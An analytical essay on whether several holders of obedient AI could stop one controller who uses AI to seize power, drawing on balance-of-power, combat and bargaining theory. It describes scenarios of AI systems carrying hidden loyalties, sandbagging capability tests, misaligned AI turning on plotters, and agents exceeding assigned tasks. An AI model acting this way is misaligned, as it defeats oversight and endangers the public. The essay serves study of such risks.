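# Many holders of aligned AI as a check on a captured controller

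## The question and the conditions a check by rivals must meet

Advanced AI could concentrate power in two ways. AI systems might escape human control and take power for themselves, or they might obey someone who uses them to take power. Some people have proposed plurality as a safeguard against the second danger. They argue that if many independent actors hold comparably capable systems, the others can contain or remove any one of them who turns to bad ends, much as branches of government check one another and alliances of states check a would-be conqueror. People disagree about whether this would work, and about whether plurality helps or hurts when the AI itself is the danger.

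Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of her engineers with AI systems that follow her instructions. She orders them to help her take over the government by making the software the company sells to the army secretly loyal to her, searching the ministries' networks for ways in, and drafting the legal case for declaring an emergency. The systems comply. Four other actors, such as two competing companies, the national security service and a foreign state, have systems that are about as capable as hers and just as obedient to their own holders. Can these four stop her? The same question arises if a head of state gives such orders to an automated army and civil service.

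*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a version of this scenario without the four peers. The US government merges frontier AI development into one project in 2030. The project's director replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has each generation of AI pass a hidden loyalty on to the next. No outside organisation can find the loyalty, because the project has outpaced every competitor. In the end, combat robots surround the White House on his order, an outcome that would be uncertain if the project had four peers.

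The controller of an AI system is the person or group whose instructions it follows. A controller is captured if someone has corrupted, coerced or replaced her, or if she has begun using the AI to seize power, as the company head has. Intent-aligned AI tries to do what its controller wants, good or bad, so a system that does what a tyrant wants counts as intent-aligned. Misaligned AI pursues aims its controller did not intend. A world is multipolar when several actors hold comparable AI power and unipolar when a single actor dominates. A controller is removable as long as others can still take away her control of the AI, by force, by pressure or by denying her resources such as chips and electricity. Removability depends on relative power, not character, so even a decent controller may be impossible to remove, and anyone who captures her gains the same protection from removal.

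### Human takeover and AI takeover

Davidson and his co-authors see a close parallel between AI takeover and human takeover. In both, humanity develops superhuman AI that then seizes power, either for itself because it is misaligned and power-seeking, or for a small group that controls it. Many of the countermeasures are also the same. For example, an audit for hidden objectives can expose both a loyalty that an executive planted in a model and a goal that arose by accident in training.

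Better alignment therefore does not remove the danger from humans. Davidson and colleagues point out that people who succeed in aligning AI might align it to one person. They also describe a mixed case in which a plotter relies on systems that only seem loyal. The coup succeeds for a while, and then the systems take power from the plotter. Visible misalignment would discourage coups, since few people would stake one on AI that might turn on them.

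But the parallel has a limit when the check comes from rivals. The four can count on their own obedient systems against the company head, but they may not be able to against a misaligned AI, because developers who use similar training methods may produce similar faults. Engineers call it correlated failure when several systems fail at once from a shared cause.

### The check that obedient AI removes

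People plotting to seize power have always needed others to help them. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) traces political power to the labour of soldiers and police who carry out orders, officials who run the state, and workers whose taxes pay for it. Ball, writing in a personal capacity on the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, takes the point from David Hume, who held that rulers have only opinion to support them. The number of people needed can be very large. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. Each person in such a project can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist.

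Once AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a plotter no longer needs to persuade soldiers or officials to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert, assuming each copy needs about as much computation as a human brain. The estimate is speculative, but the argument holds even if the number is much smaller. Strikes lose their force after the coup, and the new ruler can replace even the allies who helped. Rivals with the same automation don't need their subordinates' consent either, which may let them respond faster but also leaves less to stop them from becoming the next danger.

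Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is trying to restore the check that reluctant soldiers provided. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character the company wants its models to have, says that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic itself makes the request. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the passage. A system that reliably did this would not be intent-aligned, since it would sometimes defy its controller.

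Davidson and colleagues also want rules of this kind, but they acknowledge the difficulties. Laws, norms and instructions conflict, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal. Commanders may not trust a weapon to judge legality. A senior insider may also get hold of a version of the model without the safeguards. Where refusal is missing or fails, outside actors have to check the controller.

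### Six conditions for removal by rivals

For the four to remove the company head, six things must be true.

1. They notice the capture. An obedient system gives no sign of it, because it is doing what it always did, and the orders may come from the same person on the same account. Davidson and colleagues add that a leader could have a model underperform on purpose in capability tests, and that auditors with weaker AI than the developer's may miss a secret loyalty. Rough parity helps here, since developers of similar strength can have their systems monitor one another's in high-stakes settings.

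2. They have enough capability between them. If everyone had the capabilities that matter in a coup, Davidson and colleagues write, different actors could keep each other in check. They expect access to narrow instead. They cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and they think governments may merge projects for the sake of security. At the far end lies a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals together.

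3. They want to act. 80,000 Hours argues that preventing extreme concentration is in almost everyone's interest, including that of most powerful people, who would lose out to whoever won. An interest in preventing coups in general is weaker than a willingness to pay for stopping this one, however. The company head can offer one of the four a share or threaten another, and a third may hope to take her place. 80,000 Hours itself warns that fear of a power grab could set off a scramble for power.

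4. They can coordinate. Rivals who combine to contain or remove a stronger or more dangerous actor form a balancing coalition, and each member has to believe that the others will join. Coups often succeed by looking inevitable. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios most of the military relies on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it so that every officer hears at the same moment that the coup has broad support and is already over. Four actors who took their advice from one supplier would be open to the same trick.

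5. They act in time. Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. Progress may also feed on itself through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. A delay of a few months between a model's internal use and its release could then amount to an enormous gap, and a controller who was removable in spring might be out of reach by summer.

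6. They do it without a worse catastrophe. Removal might take sabotage, cyberattack or war, and the harm could exceed that of the rule it ended. Plurality also has a standing price, because each additional holder of a dangerous capability is one more who might use it. How high the price runs depends largely on the offence-defence balance, that is, on how costly a successful attack is compared with preventing it.

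The same group of rivals has to meet all six conditions in the same episode. If each condition held independently with probability 0.8, all six would hold with probability 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. That figure is only an illustration, and the conditions are surely not independent, since early notice gives the rivals more time and a wide margin of strength makes up for clumsy coordination. Two or three of the four may also be enough.

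The check can work as a deterrent, without anyone using it. Davidson and colleagues think many potential usurpers are opportunists who would try to seize power only if they had a clear opening. A company head who expects the four to respond may never give the order. This deterrence still requires that the six conditions hold, or at least that she believes they do.

### The dispute of 2015

The case for many holders goes back to December 2015, when OpenAI was founded as a non-profit laboratory. Its announcement said that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and, in the version on its page today, "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). The wording at the time was the more careful "as is possible safely", which appears in both MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and the press release reproduced in Conn's *OpenAI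 Announced* (2015).

OpenAI's founders had a check by rivals in mind. Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, quotes an account of a dinner at which they discussed whether a few systems under big corporations or a large number of independent ones would be safer. They settled on the large number, as checks and balances on each other. The journalist Steven Levy asked the two co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether open AI would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most humans are good and that their collective force contains the bad ones. He said many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way, whereas nothing could counteract a single dominant AI in Dr. Evil's hands. He took for granted that the good majority would notice, combine and act soon enough.

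Within a week, the blogger Scott Alexander responded to the Levy interview in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), arguing that Dr. Evil was the wrong person to worry about. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Dr. Amoral skips the tests, so he wins if both start with the same research, and publishing the research gives them that equal start. Alexander assumes a hard takeoff, a jump from feeble to superhuman AI within perhaps weeks, which leaves no period in which many people hold comparable systems. He also assumes that powerful AI is hard to control, so that nobody "uses" it at all.

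Alexander concedes that if those assumptions fail, so that AI improves slowly and is easy to adjust, many roughly equal AIs would probably exist, the worry would be who controls them, and OpenAI's model would make the most sense. He also considers AI that is obedient but improves quickly. He reasons that a government would probably act against anyone who became even a quarter as powerful as itself, so a usurper would have to become more powerful than the US military before it could respond. If well-behaved AI made that possible, Dr. Evil would be a real threat, and giving him the research would be a mistake. Assuming that AI reliably obeys therefore removes Alexander's control problem but not his concern about speed.

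The replies also concerned speed and scale. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing resources, which would keep it out of reach of a careless amateur with a download. He was more afraid of large secret projects. Inside OpenAI, research director Ilya Sutskever granted much of Alexander's case. In a message that Willison (2024) reproduces, he accepted that open-sourcing everything could help someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build an unsafe AI, and wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI drew nearer. A later OpenAI mission statement promised to distribute the benefits of artificial general intelligence widely. This differs from distributing the AI itself, because receiving benefits from a system they do not control gives people no means of checking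 its controller.

### Present positions

Few people now defend either extreme. Davidson and colleagues want several trusted actors to share dangerous capabilities. They would give strategic advice to nearly everyone, cyber capabilities first to those who defend critical systems, and weapons research to a few public bodies that watch one another. They oppose a single centralised project unless other risks make it necessary. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme concentration of power among the most pressing problems, but finds it unclear whether concentration would on balance raise or lower the other risks from AI, since a sole developer would feel less pressure to skimp on safety. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos*, treats exclusive access as a near-term threat because Anthropic let only a restricted group use Mythos, a model that finds and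 exploits software vulnerabilities by itself. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that safety depends on who holds most of the computing power. Seth Herd, who writes on alignment, argues that the spread of obedient AI ends in attack.

Ball, writing in August 2026, argues for a balance of power and against the most radical decentralisation. He takes as his model the founders of the United States, who borrowed the language of Newtonian mechanics. He notes that a solar system is not maximally decentralised, because moons orbit planets and planets orbit a sun. He thinks a society has the balance wrong if any malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people, or if one company or a small group of companies determines the shape of the economy. He adds that decentralisation does not remove risks that start with the AI, and cites the incident at Hugging Face, a platform for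 sharing AI models, in which AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks and built on one another's discoveries. Ball does not say how many centres of power a balance needs, or how close to equal in power they must be.

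## Theory: when rivals are strong enough and willing to remove a controller

Ball leaves open how much power the other actors need. Boaz Barak of Harvard and OpenAI gives a partial answer in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025). He assumes that developers can make AI systems intent-aligned and truthful about what they do. Some systems will still obey bad people, but Barak thinks the world can cope with those if the vast majority of inference compute (the computing power that runs AI systems after training) serves systems that obey responsible actors, and if people work to tilt the offence-defence balance towards the defender.

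In a later essay, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he gives a reason for counting compute. Standard game theory assumes that both players know every available move and can calculate without limit. But a player with far more intelligence could predict the other's strategy and find moves the other has never thought of. If intelligence grows with compute, then good actors who hold most of the compute, and use it wisely, could turn many contests in the defender's favour. This is close to what alignment researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption, that a majority can copy whatever a minority does with its resources.

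Barak's condition covers the total compute that responsible actors hold, but not how they divide it. If one trustworthy company runs 90% of the world's inference compute, the condition holds until someone captures that company, and then it fails. For the condition to survive the capture of any single holder, the others must still have a vast majority of the compute. If "vast majority" means 80%, no holder may have more than 20%, so there must be at least five. Barak does favour competition, partly because a company with a close rival loses customers if it keeps its best models for internal use.

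In the 2026 essay he applies the argument to government. Legislatures and courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive, so they may be unable to check an executive that moves at AI speed. He wants oversight bodies, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong AI too. These actors need far less compute than an army or an AI company, because their job is to notice and expose abuses. For example, a court could read ten million government messages in a day with less than a tenth of the world's data centres. Someone with force would still have to act on what the court found, because it could not shut down another party's data centre itself.

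### Which coalitions can win

In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (1986), Niou and Ordeshook assumed that national leaders want more resources but put their countries' survival first. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose developed the theory in *The Balance of Power* (1989). They call a system stable when no state risks losing its sovereignty, and resource stable when wealth and power shift only because some economies grow faster than others. In the chapter *System stability and the balance of power*, they conclude that both kinds of stability are possible among any number of states.

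In the basic model, each state holds some amount of a single resource, which it can transfer in any quantity and which also measures its strength in war. A coalition with more than half of the total can defeat everyone outside it and divide their resources. A state can bargain for its survival if its joining would turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one. Otherwise, the others can eliminate it.

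Suppose the company head holds 40% of the world's AI capability and has three rivals: a competing company with 25%, a foreign state with 20% and the national security service with 15%. Together the rivals hold 60%, but no two of them hold more than 45%, so they have a majority only if all three join. She needs just one partner. Even the security service, the weakest rival, would bring her to 55%. The service's 15% therefore counts for as much as the competing company's 25%, since the rivals lose their majority if either one leaves. If the shares were 35%, 30%, 30% and 5% instead, the smallest holder could never change the result, and nobody would have a reason to protect it.

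In the model, the company head can also escape the coalition by offering 25 of her 40 units to the competing company, which would then hold 50. The competing company could not safely gain more by defeating her, because the remaining actors would unite against anyone about to pass half. It therefore has reason to accept the offer and avoid a fight. The head keeps 15 units and her independence.

Balance-of-power theory describes a weaker check than defenders of plurality want. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990), Niou and Ordeshook assumed that no one enforces agreements. They found at least one abstract world, which they compare to the frictionless planes of introductory physics, where a balance of power ensures the sovereignty of all states, including the aggressor. Wagner, in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, used a different game and found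 that systems of two to five actors can also be stable. These models explain how rivals might keep a captured controller from conquering them. They give little reason to expect rivals to remove her, and none to expect them to rescue the people already under her rule.

AI capability also differs from the resource in the model. A state that gives away a province loses it, but a company that gives away a copy of a trained AI system keeps the original. The company head could therefore win over a rival while giving up less than the model implies. The rivals could also strengthen one another by sharing AI systems without losing them. Chips and electricity are more like provinces, so the model fits better if they are what limits an actor's strength.

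### Fighting together and fighting one at a time

A majority helps only if its members act together. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester and the Russian officer M. Osipov showed why during the First World War, with equations for how two armies wear each other down. In modern combat, where every soldier can aim at any enemy within range, each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If A and B are the sizes of two equally skilled forces, then

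dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA,

where k is the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units. It follows that A² − B² stays constant throughout the battle. Strength therefore grows with the square of numbers, which gives the result its name, Lanchester's square law. The winner ends with the square root of the difference between the two squares.

If capability shares behaved like soldiers, the company head would have these prospects:

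| Who fights | Strengths | Winner | Units the winner has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three rivals together | 60 against 40 | Rivals | about 45 |
| Security service stays out | 45 against 40 | Rivals | about 21 |
| Foreign state stays out | 40 against 40 | Nobody | 0 |
| Competing company stays out | 35 against 40 | Company head | about 19 |
| Security service joins the head | 45 against 55 | Head and service | about 32 |
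| Rivals fight one at a time | 40 against 25, then 20, then 15 | Company head | about 19 |

In the last case, she has about 31 units left after fighting the competing company and about 24 after fighting the foreign state, and she still beats the security service. The order of the fights makes no difference. She defeats rivals who together had 50% more units than she did because each fought her alone.

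That conclusion depends on the square law. Lanchester also described ancient combat, in which soldiers fought in single pairs and extra soldiers had to wait their turn. Under this linear law, the two sides lose units at the same rate, so only totals matter. The company head would have 15 units left after defeating the competing company, and would then lose to the foreign state. The rivals would not need to coordinate, as long as they kept fighting.

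The square law assumes that every unit can reach every enemy, that attackers switch at once from a destroyed target to a live one, that losses are gradual, and that nobody brings in reinforcements. Conflict between AI systems could violate each of these assumptions. A company can restore destroyed copies of a model from a backup, so the losses that matter are in chips, power and trained staff. A single software flaw might disable all of one side's systems within minutes, whether the attacker had 40 units or 15. If the defenders find the flaw first, they can patch it everywhere, and the attacker's numbers then give it no advantage. Naval planners use a model of missile warfare that is closer to this kind of conflict. Each side fires a salvo and the other intercepts what it can, so a side that shoots first and gets enough missiles through may face no return fire. In such a contest, the timing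 of the first strike could matter more than whether the rivals have 60 units or 45.

The figures in the table therefore illustrate how much the value of a coalition depends on the form of the conflict; they are not forecasts. If advantages in AI accumulate the way they do with aimed fire, rivals that coordinate slowly could lose a war that their combined strength should let them win.

### Why a rival may stay out

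The same table shows why a rival who wants the company head gone might still not fight. If all three rivals join, the coalition loses about 15 of its 60 units, including about 4 of the security service's. If the service stays out, the other two still win, but they lose about 13 more units than they would have with its help. The service then has 15 units to their 21, instead of about 11 to their 34. Free-riding leaves it better off in absolute terms and much better off relative to its allies. But the foreign state can reason the same way, and if it also stays out, the competing company faces the head alone and loses.

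The company head can add to these temptations by paying rivals to stay out or to change sides. But an actor that joins her has to consider what happens afterwards. If she and the service defeat the other two, there are 45 captured units to divide, and the service would need 35 of them to hold half of the total and be safe from her. She has a strong incentive to promise the service those 35 units, then keep them for herself once the others are gone. A service that wants to survive should foresee this and refuse. It may still join if it believes she will win regardless, since a junior partner can hope for better treatment than a defeated enemy. Scholars of alliances call this bandwagoning. Not all three-state models that allow an actor to wait or to join the attacker produce a general tendency to balance.

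The rivals may also disagree about who has been captured. The head can accuse the competing company of plotting a coup and present her own preparations as defence, and no higher authority can settle the dispute. Suppose that in any year there is a 1% chance that someone captures her company, and that each rival's monitoring detects 90% of real captures but gives a false alarm in 5% of years without one. A rival that sees an alarm should put the chance of a real capture at only about 15%, which hardly justifies a war. Two independent alarms raise it to 77% and three to 98%. Rivals that are right to hesitate on their own evidence could therefore become justifiably confident by sharing it. If all three rivals run the same monitoring model, however, the second and third alarms may only repeat the first one's error.

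Barak suggests using AI monitors to oversee democratic governments, where a law can require the inspection. A government could let a monitor see far more classified material than it would show a human, because people can erase the monitor's memory afterward. Nobody can hide wrongdoing from it in a mass of documents. Such a monitor could also give the company head's rivals a common set of facts, but she would have to let it in, or they would have to treat her refusal as evidence against her.

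Even rivals who agree about the danger may fear what follows her removal, because her data centres and models would remain. If the competing company took them over intact, it would hold 65 units and could overpower the foreign state and the security service together. These two might prefer a captured controller with 40 units to an apparently decent one with 65, particularly if they cannot tell how long it will stay decent. Before anyone acts, the coalition needs to agree on who gets the assets or whether to destroy them, and it needs some reason to think that its strongest member will honour the agreement.

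### Seventy small holders

Dividing the same capability among more holders changes these problems without removing them. Suppose the company head has 30 units and 70 other actors have 1 each. If those who do not join stay neutral, at least 31 must join to outnumber her. If all 70 would join, no single defection breaks the coalition. To stop it by bribery, she must persuade 40 holders to stay out, which would leave each side with 30 units, or 20 to change sides, which would give each side 50.

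Suppose each of the 70 decides independently, with the same probability of joining. If that probability is 0.5, 35 are expected to join, and the chance that at least 31 do is about 86%. If it is 0.35, the expected number is 24.5 and the chance falls to about 7%. For the three rivals in the earlier example, who all had to join, the chances would be 12.5% and about 4% respectively. Large numbers make the outcome more predictable, so they help greatly when average willingness is above the threshold of 31 in 70, or about 44%, but they can't make up for willingness well below it.

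Real holders would not decide independently, because they read the same news, use the same advisers and watch one another. In one example, holders get a clear warning half the time, and each then has a 0.8 chance of joining. The rest of the time they are confused, and each has a 0.2 chance. The average is still 0.5, but the coalition now succeeds only about half the time, when the warning is clear. Shared influences can also help. If the clear warning comes one time in four, average willingness is 0.35, and the chance of success is about 25%, instead of the 7% it would be if holders decided independently. Because a common signal to act helps when holders are reluctant, the company head has a strong reason to control or discredit whoever might send one.

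Free-riding gets worse as the number of holders grows. If each of the other 69 holders joins with probability 0.5, a given holder decides the outcome only when exactly 30 of them join, which happens about one time in nineteen. A holder who cares only about her own gains and losses will therefore join only if removing the head is worth at least about nineteen times what she loses by joining. In the example with three rivals, each decides the outcome one time in four, so removal need only be worth four times that loss.

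The losses a holder can expect also depend on how many others join. Under the square law, a coalition of 31 would beat the head's 30 but lose three quarters of its strength, while all 70 together would lose about a tenth. Many holders would gladly join a coalition of 70 but refuse to join one of 31, so each holder's decision depends on how many others she thinks are brave enough to join. A public commitment that takes effect only once enough others have signed would reduce this fear, provided the signatories keep to it.

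### Why the parties might settle, and why they might fight

So far the company head has either fought or paid someone to stay out, but she could also negotiate with the coalition as a whole. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why rational leaders ever fight when they could agree on the likely result in advance and avoid destroying things both sides value. Suppose the whole stake is worth 1 and the company head wins a war with probability p. Whoever wins, she loses c₁ from the fighting and the rivals lose c₂. She therefore expects p − c₁ from war, and they expect 1 − p − c₂. Both sides do better than war under any settlement that gives her between p − c₁ and p + c₂. If p is 0.4 and each side's losses are 0.1, that range is 0.3 to 0.5.

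Fearon's argument implies that rivals may leave a captured controller in place even when they are the stronger side. In this example the coalition would probably win, yet it does better by letting her stay with between 30% and 50% of what is in dispute. The people she rules may have no part in the negotiation. The rivals would remove her only if bargaining failed, or if they valued her removal so highly that they would not let her keep even a small share. She may face prison or death if she gives up, in which case only a settlement that leaves her some power would appeal to her.

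Fearon finds two main ways in which bargaining between rational states fails. In one, leaders have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chance at one half if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not just announce this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. The bargaining range disappears when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 by a margin greater than the combined damage war would do them, as a share of the stake. If the stake is control of the whole future and war would do each side damage worth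 only 1% of it, then a combined overconfidence of more than 2 percentage points is enough.

War can also break out when both sides agree about the facts but neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to an open fight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Let p₁ be the head's chance of winning if she strikes first and p₂ her chance if the rivals do. No self-enforcing peace exists when p₁ − p₂ exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting, c₁ + c₂. With chances of 0.7 and 0.4 and losses of 0.1 each, the advantage of striking first is 0.3 and the combined losses are 0.2, so at least one side always gains by attacking. Fearon doubts that states have often faced so large a first-strike advantage, even in July 1914. He thinks such advantages more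 often narrow the range of bargains that can hold and make other causes of war worse.

He gives more weight to preventive war, in which a declining side attacks before its rival grows stronger. Suppose the company head's chance of winning a war is 0.4 this year and will be 0.6 from next year on. Each side values each year's stake at 0.9 times the previous year's, and the rivals would lose the equivalent of two years' full stake by fighting, even if they won. Next year she will be able to demand 80% of everything from then on. Even if she gives the rivals the whole stake this year, peace is worth 2.8 years' stake to them, while war now is worth 4, so they attack. If her chance were going to rise only to 0.45, peace could be worth up to 4.15 and they could settle. She might prefer to limit her later demands, but nothing would hold her to those limits once she is stronger.

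Powell (2006) traces several of these failures to a common cause. First-strike advantages, preventive war and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights, all involve large and rapid shifts in the distribution of power. Control over AI fits this description because the parties would fight with the same computing power they were trying to divide. A captured controller whose systems are improving quickly may therefore provoke an attack that it would avoid if they were stagnant. Rivals might even attack an innocent leader because of what she could do later.

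### Advisers, verification and merger

Some people expect advanced AI to solve these problems, but it could prevent wars of miscalculation and still leave the company head in control. In an optimistic version, each side's AI knows so much about the others that everyone can predict who would win, and the weaker side gives way without a fight. If the company head is the stronger side, for instance because one of the three rivals has stayed out, the rivals would be the ones to give way, which is the outcome plurality was supposed to prevent.

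Better advice does not make private information public, either. An obedient adviser tells its own controller the truth but tells her rivals whatever she orders, so the rivals have to discount what it says, as the Germans in July 1914 discounted Russian warnings as bluster. In Fearon's model, preventive war occurs even though both sides agree about their chances of winning. An adviser that forecasts the head's growth more accurately might even persuade the rivals to attack sooner.

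Verification addresses the problem more directly, because it could show that the head has not moved her chips, started a large training run or prepared an attack. Barak sees difficulties even with verifying an agreed pause in AI development. Inspectors may be unable to tell safety research from capability research, and a developer might disguise training as ordinary use of a model. Very intrusive inspection could concentrate power in whoever conducts it. Showing an opponent enough to convince him can also show him how to win, which is the difficulty Japan faced in 1904.

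Rivals might instead reduce how much they have to take on trust. Fearon points out that a rising state can avoid attack by transferring some of its new strength to others, a practice European diplomats once called compensation. The company head could place a quarter of her chips under joint control each time her systems improved. Such transfers work best in small steps. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few islands partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and Finland and the Soviet Union fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. If a single transfer of chips or model weights gave the recipient a decisive lead, the recipient would then pose the same danger.

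The most ambitious proposal is a negotiated merger. The four holders would build a single AI system that pursued a mixture of their aims, weighted to reflect what each could expect from fighting, and then hand it their resources. Because war wastes resources, Fearon's reasoning implies that some set of weights would leave all four better off than war. Once the new system was in charge, no separate party would remain to break the agreement, so a merger could in principle solve the commitment problem that treaties leave unsolved.

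To reach that point, someone would still have to build the joint system, and each of the others would have to confirm that it has no hidden loyalty to its builder. The parties would then have to give up their own systems at nearly the same moment, since whoever waits can attack the rest. Transferring control in stages would reduce the risk at each step if power shifted smoothly, but not if a small remaining advantage were enough to win. Agreement would also be harder if one party cared little about near-term destruction and a great deal about owning everything afterwards, because that party would see little benefit in avoiding a war.

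A merger would also reward capture. The company head controls 40% of the world's capability, so weighting each party's aims by fighting strength would permanently build a large part of hers into the joint system, regardless of how she gained her position. If the parties later regretted the terms, or the system turned out to be misaligned, no independent actor could remove it.

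## Theory: how a head start can put a controller out of reach

So far the four holders' shares of capability have stayed fixed. But AI improves quickly, and if it improves fast enough, a developer only a few months ahead can hold a much larger share than its rivals.

Effective AI labour is the amount of work an actor's AI systems can do, counting both the number of copies it can run and the quality of each copy. Suppose it doubles every T months for everyone, and three equal rivals reach each level L months after the leader. The leader then has 2^(L/T) times as much as each rival. A lead of four months gives these results:

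| Doubling time (T) | Leader's AI labour compared with each rival's | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | about 1.3 times | 30% |
| 4 months | 2 times | 40% |
| 1 month | 16 times | 84% |

These figures are illustrative, and a later section covers the gaps measured between developers in 2026. In the middle row, the leader holds 40%, as the company head did in the earlier example. She passes half of the total once she has three times as much as each rival, which takes a lead of about 1.6 doubling times. If the square law applies and she can fight her rivals one at a time, a lead of about 0.8 doubling times is enough.

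If AI labour grows at the same steady rate for everyone, the ratio between the leader's and each rival's stays the same. The ratio rises when the leader's growth speeds up first. For example, suppose AI labour doubles every 12 months until a developer's systems can take over its research, and every month after that. If the company head reaches that point four months before her three rivals, she has 1.3 times as much AI labour as each of them that day. About six weeks later she has more than all three combined, so the rivals would have those six weeks to notice, agree and act. By the time they reach the same point, she has 16 times as much as each.

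### How strongly AI research feeds on itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if developers added no more researchers or chips. More capable AI makes research more productive, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI. This loop speeds up or dies out depending on how much of each gain carries over to the next step. Even if AI fully automates research, progress may not accelerate, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the AI's ability to find them.

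They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency, which halves the computation needed to train an equally capable model, adds about 4.5 points. They also assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. Under these assumptions, the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Using the gains that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has added around 9% since the launch of coding agents, about three-fifths of the threshold.

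This is a rough estimate, and the true figure may be rising. Technical workers in one survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic put the figure for its Mythos Preview model at about 4 times. Outsiders know almost nothing about how much developers spend on running AI for research. In a note for the AI-testing organisation METR (2026), two of the economists called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says AI is already speeding up the company's research, though the company has not reached fully autonomous self-improvement and does not consider it inevitable.

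Acceleration could also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes that each use half of the total computing power. If AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. A single extra doubling would take the company head from 1.3 to 2.5 times each rival's AI labour, which is still less than the three rivals have together. A fourfold gain would give her more than their combined total. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential, because adding more agents and computing power also adds waste and repetition.

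AI could also become far better at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, without improving as much at other work. The company head might then be years ahead of her rivals in AI research but have only slightly better weapons or political advice.

### What narrows a lead

Knowledge spreads when researchers publish or change employers, and when rivals study a product after its release. Theft can close part of the gap at once. If the company head's 16-fold advantage came from a model four times as productive and four times as many chips, a rival who stole the model would still be behind by a factor of four. Shared suppliers also limit how far anyone can get ahead, because rivals can buy the same chips and a supplier can refuse to sell to a developer it distrusts.

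Diminishing returns lengthen the doubling time, so a lead of the same number of months gives a smaller advantage. Chips, factories and energy also limit growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. If AI labour grew only as fast as chips, a four-month lead would give a 1.5-fold advantage in AI labour. If the yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency carried over fully from training AI systems to running them, AI labour would grow about tenfold a year and the same lead would give a 2.1-fold advantage. By this rough estimate, the middle row of the table is closest to recent trends.

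### Exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues describe a path to a coup that begins when a few people gain exclusive access to the most powerful AI systems. Frontier AI resembles a natural monopoly, because building a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little. A project that gets ahead can use its lead to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage them. It may keep its best hacking and weapons-research systems internal for good safety reasons, but this also denies them to anyone who could check its power. Its rivals may also not know how far ahead it is.

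Access then narrows inside the project. A chief executive can demand to use the systems without monitoring, arguing that this saves time or reduces legal liability. A head of state can make the same demand by citing national security. Many employees now need the strongest models for their work, but once AI does the research, they may lose both their jobs and their access.

The next step is military. Raising a private army today takes many people and a long time, so the government would notice. Davidson and colleagues think that one project's AI could do more intellectual work on military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and that automated factories would employ no workers who might talk. In one of their scenarios, a company builds a huge number of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive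 orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones that can neutralise officials. The rivals could see the factories in this scenario and still not know what they were about to produce.

The state's automated forces might not be able to stop her. If one project has by far the best AI for weapons design, its systems may design most of the country's autonomous weapons. Davidson and colleagues point out that hurried designers may use the same software and techniques across many weapons, so a few flaws could expose most of the arsenal to hacking. The leader would be well placed to find those flaws, since her systems wrote the software.

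She would not have to take over all the forces. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that secretly controlling 10% of them could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Weapons that wait for clear legal orders might well stay inactive in such a crisis.

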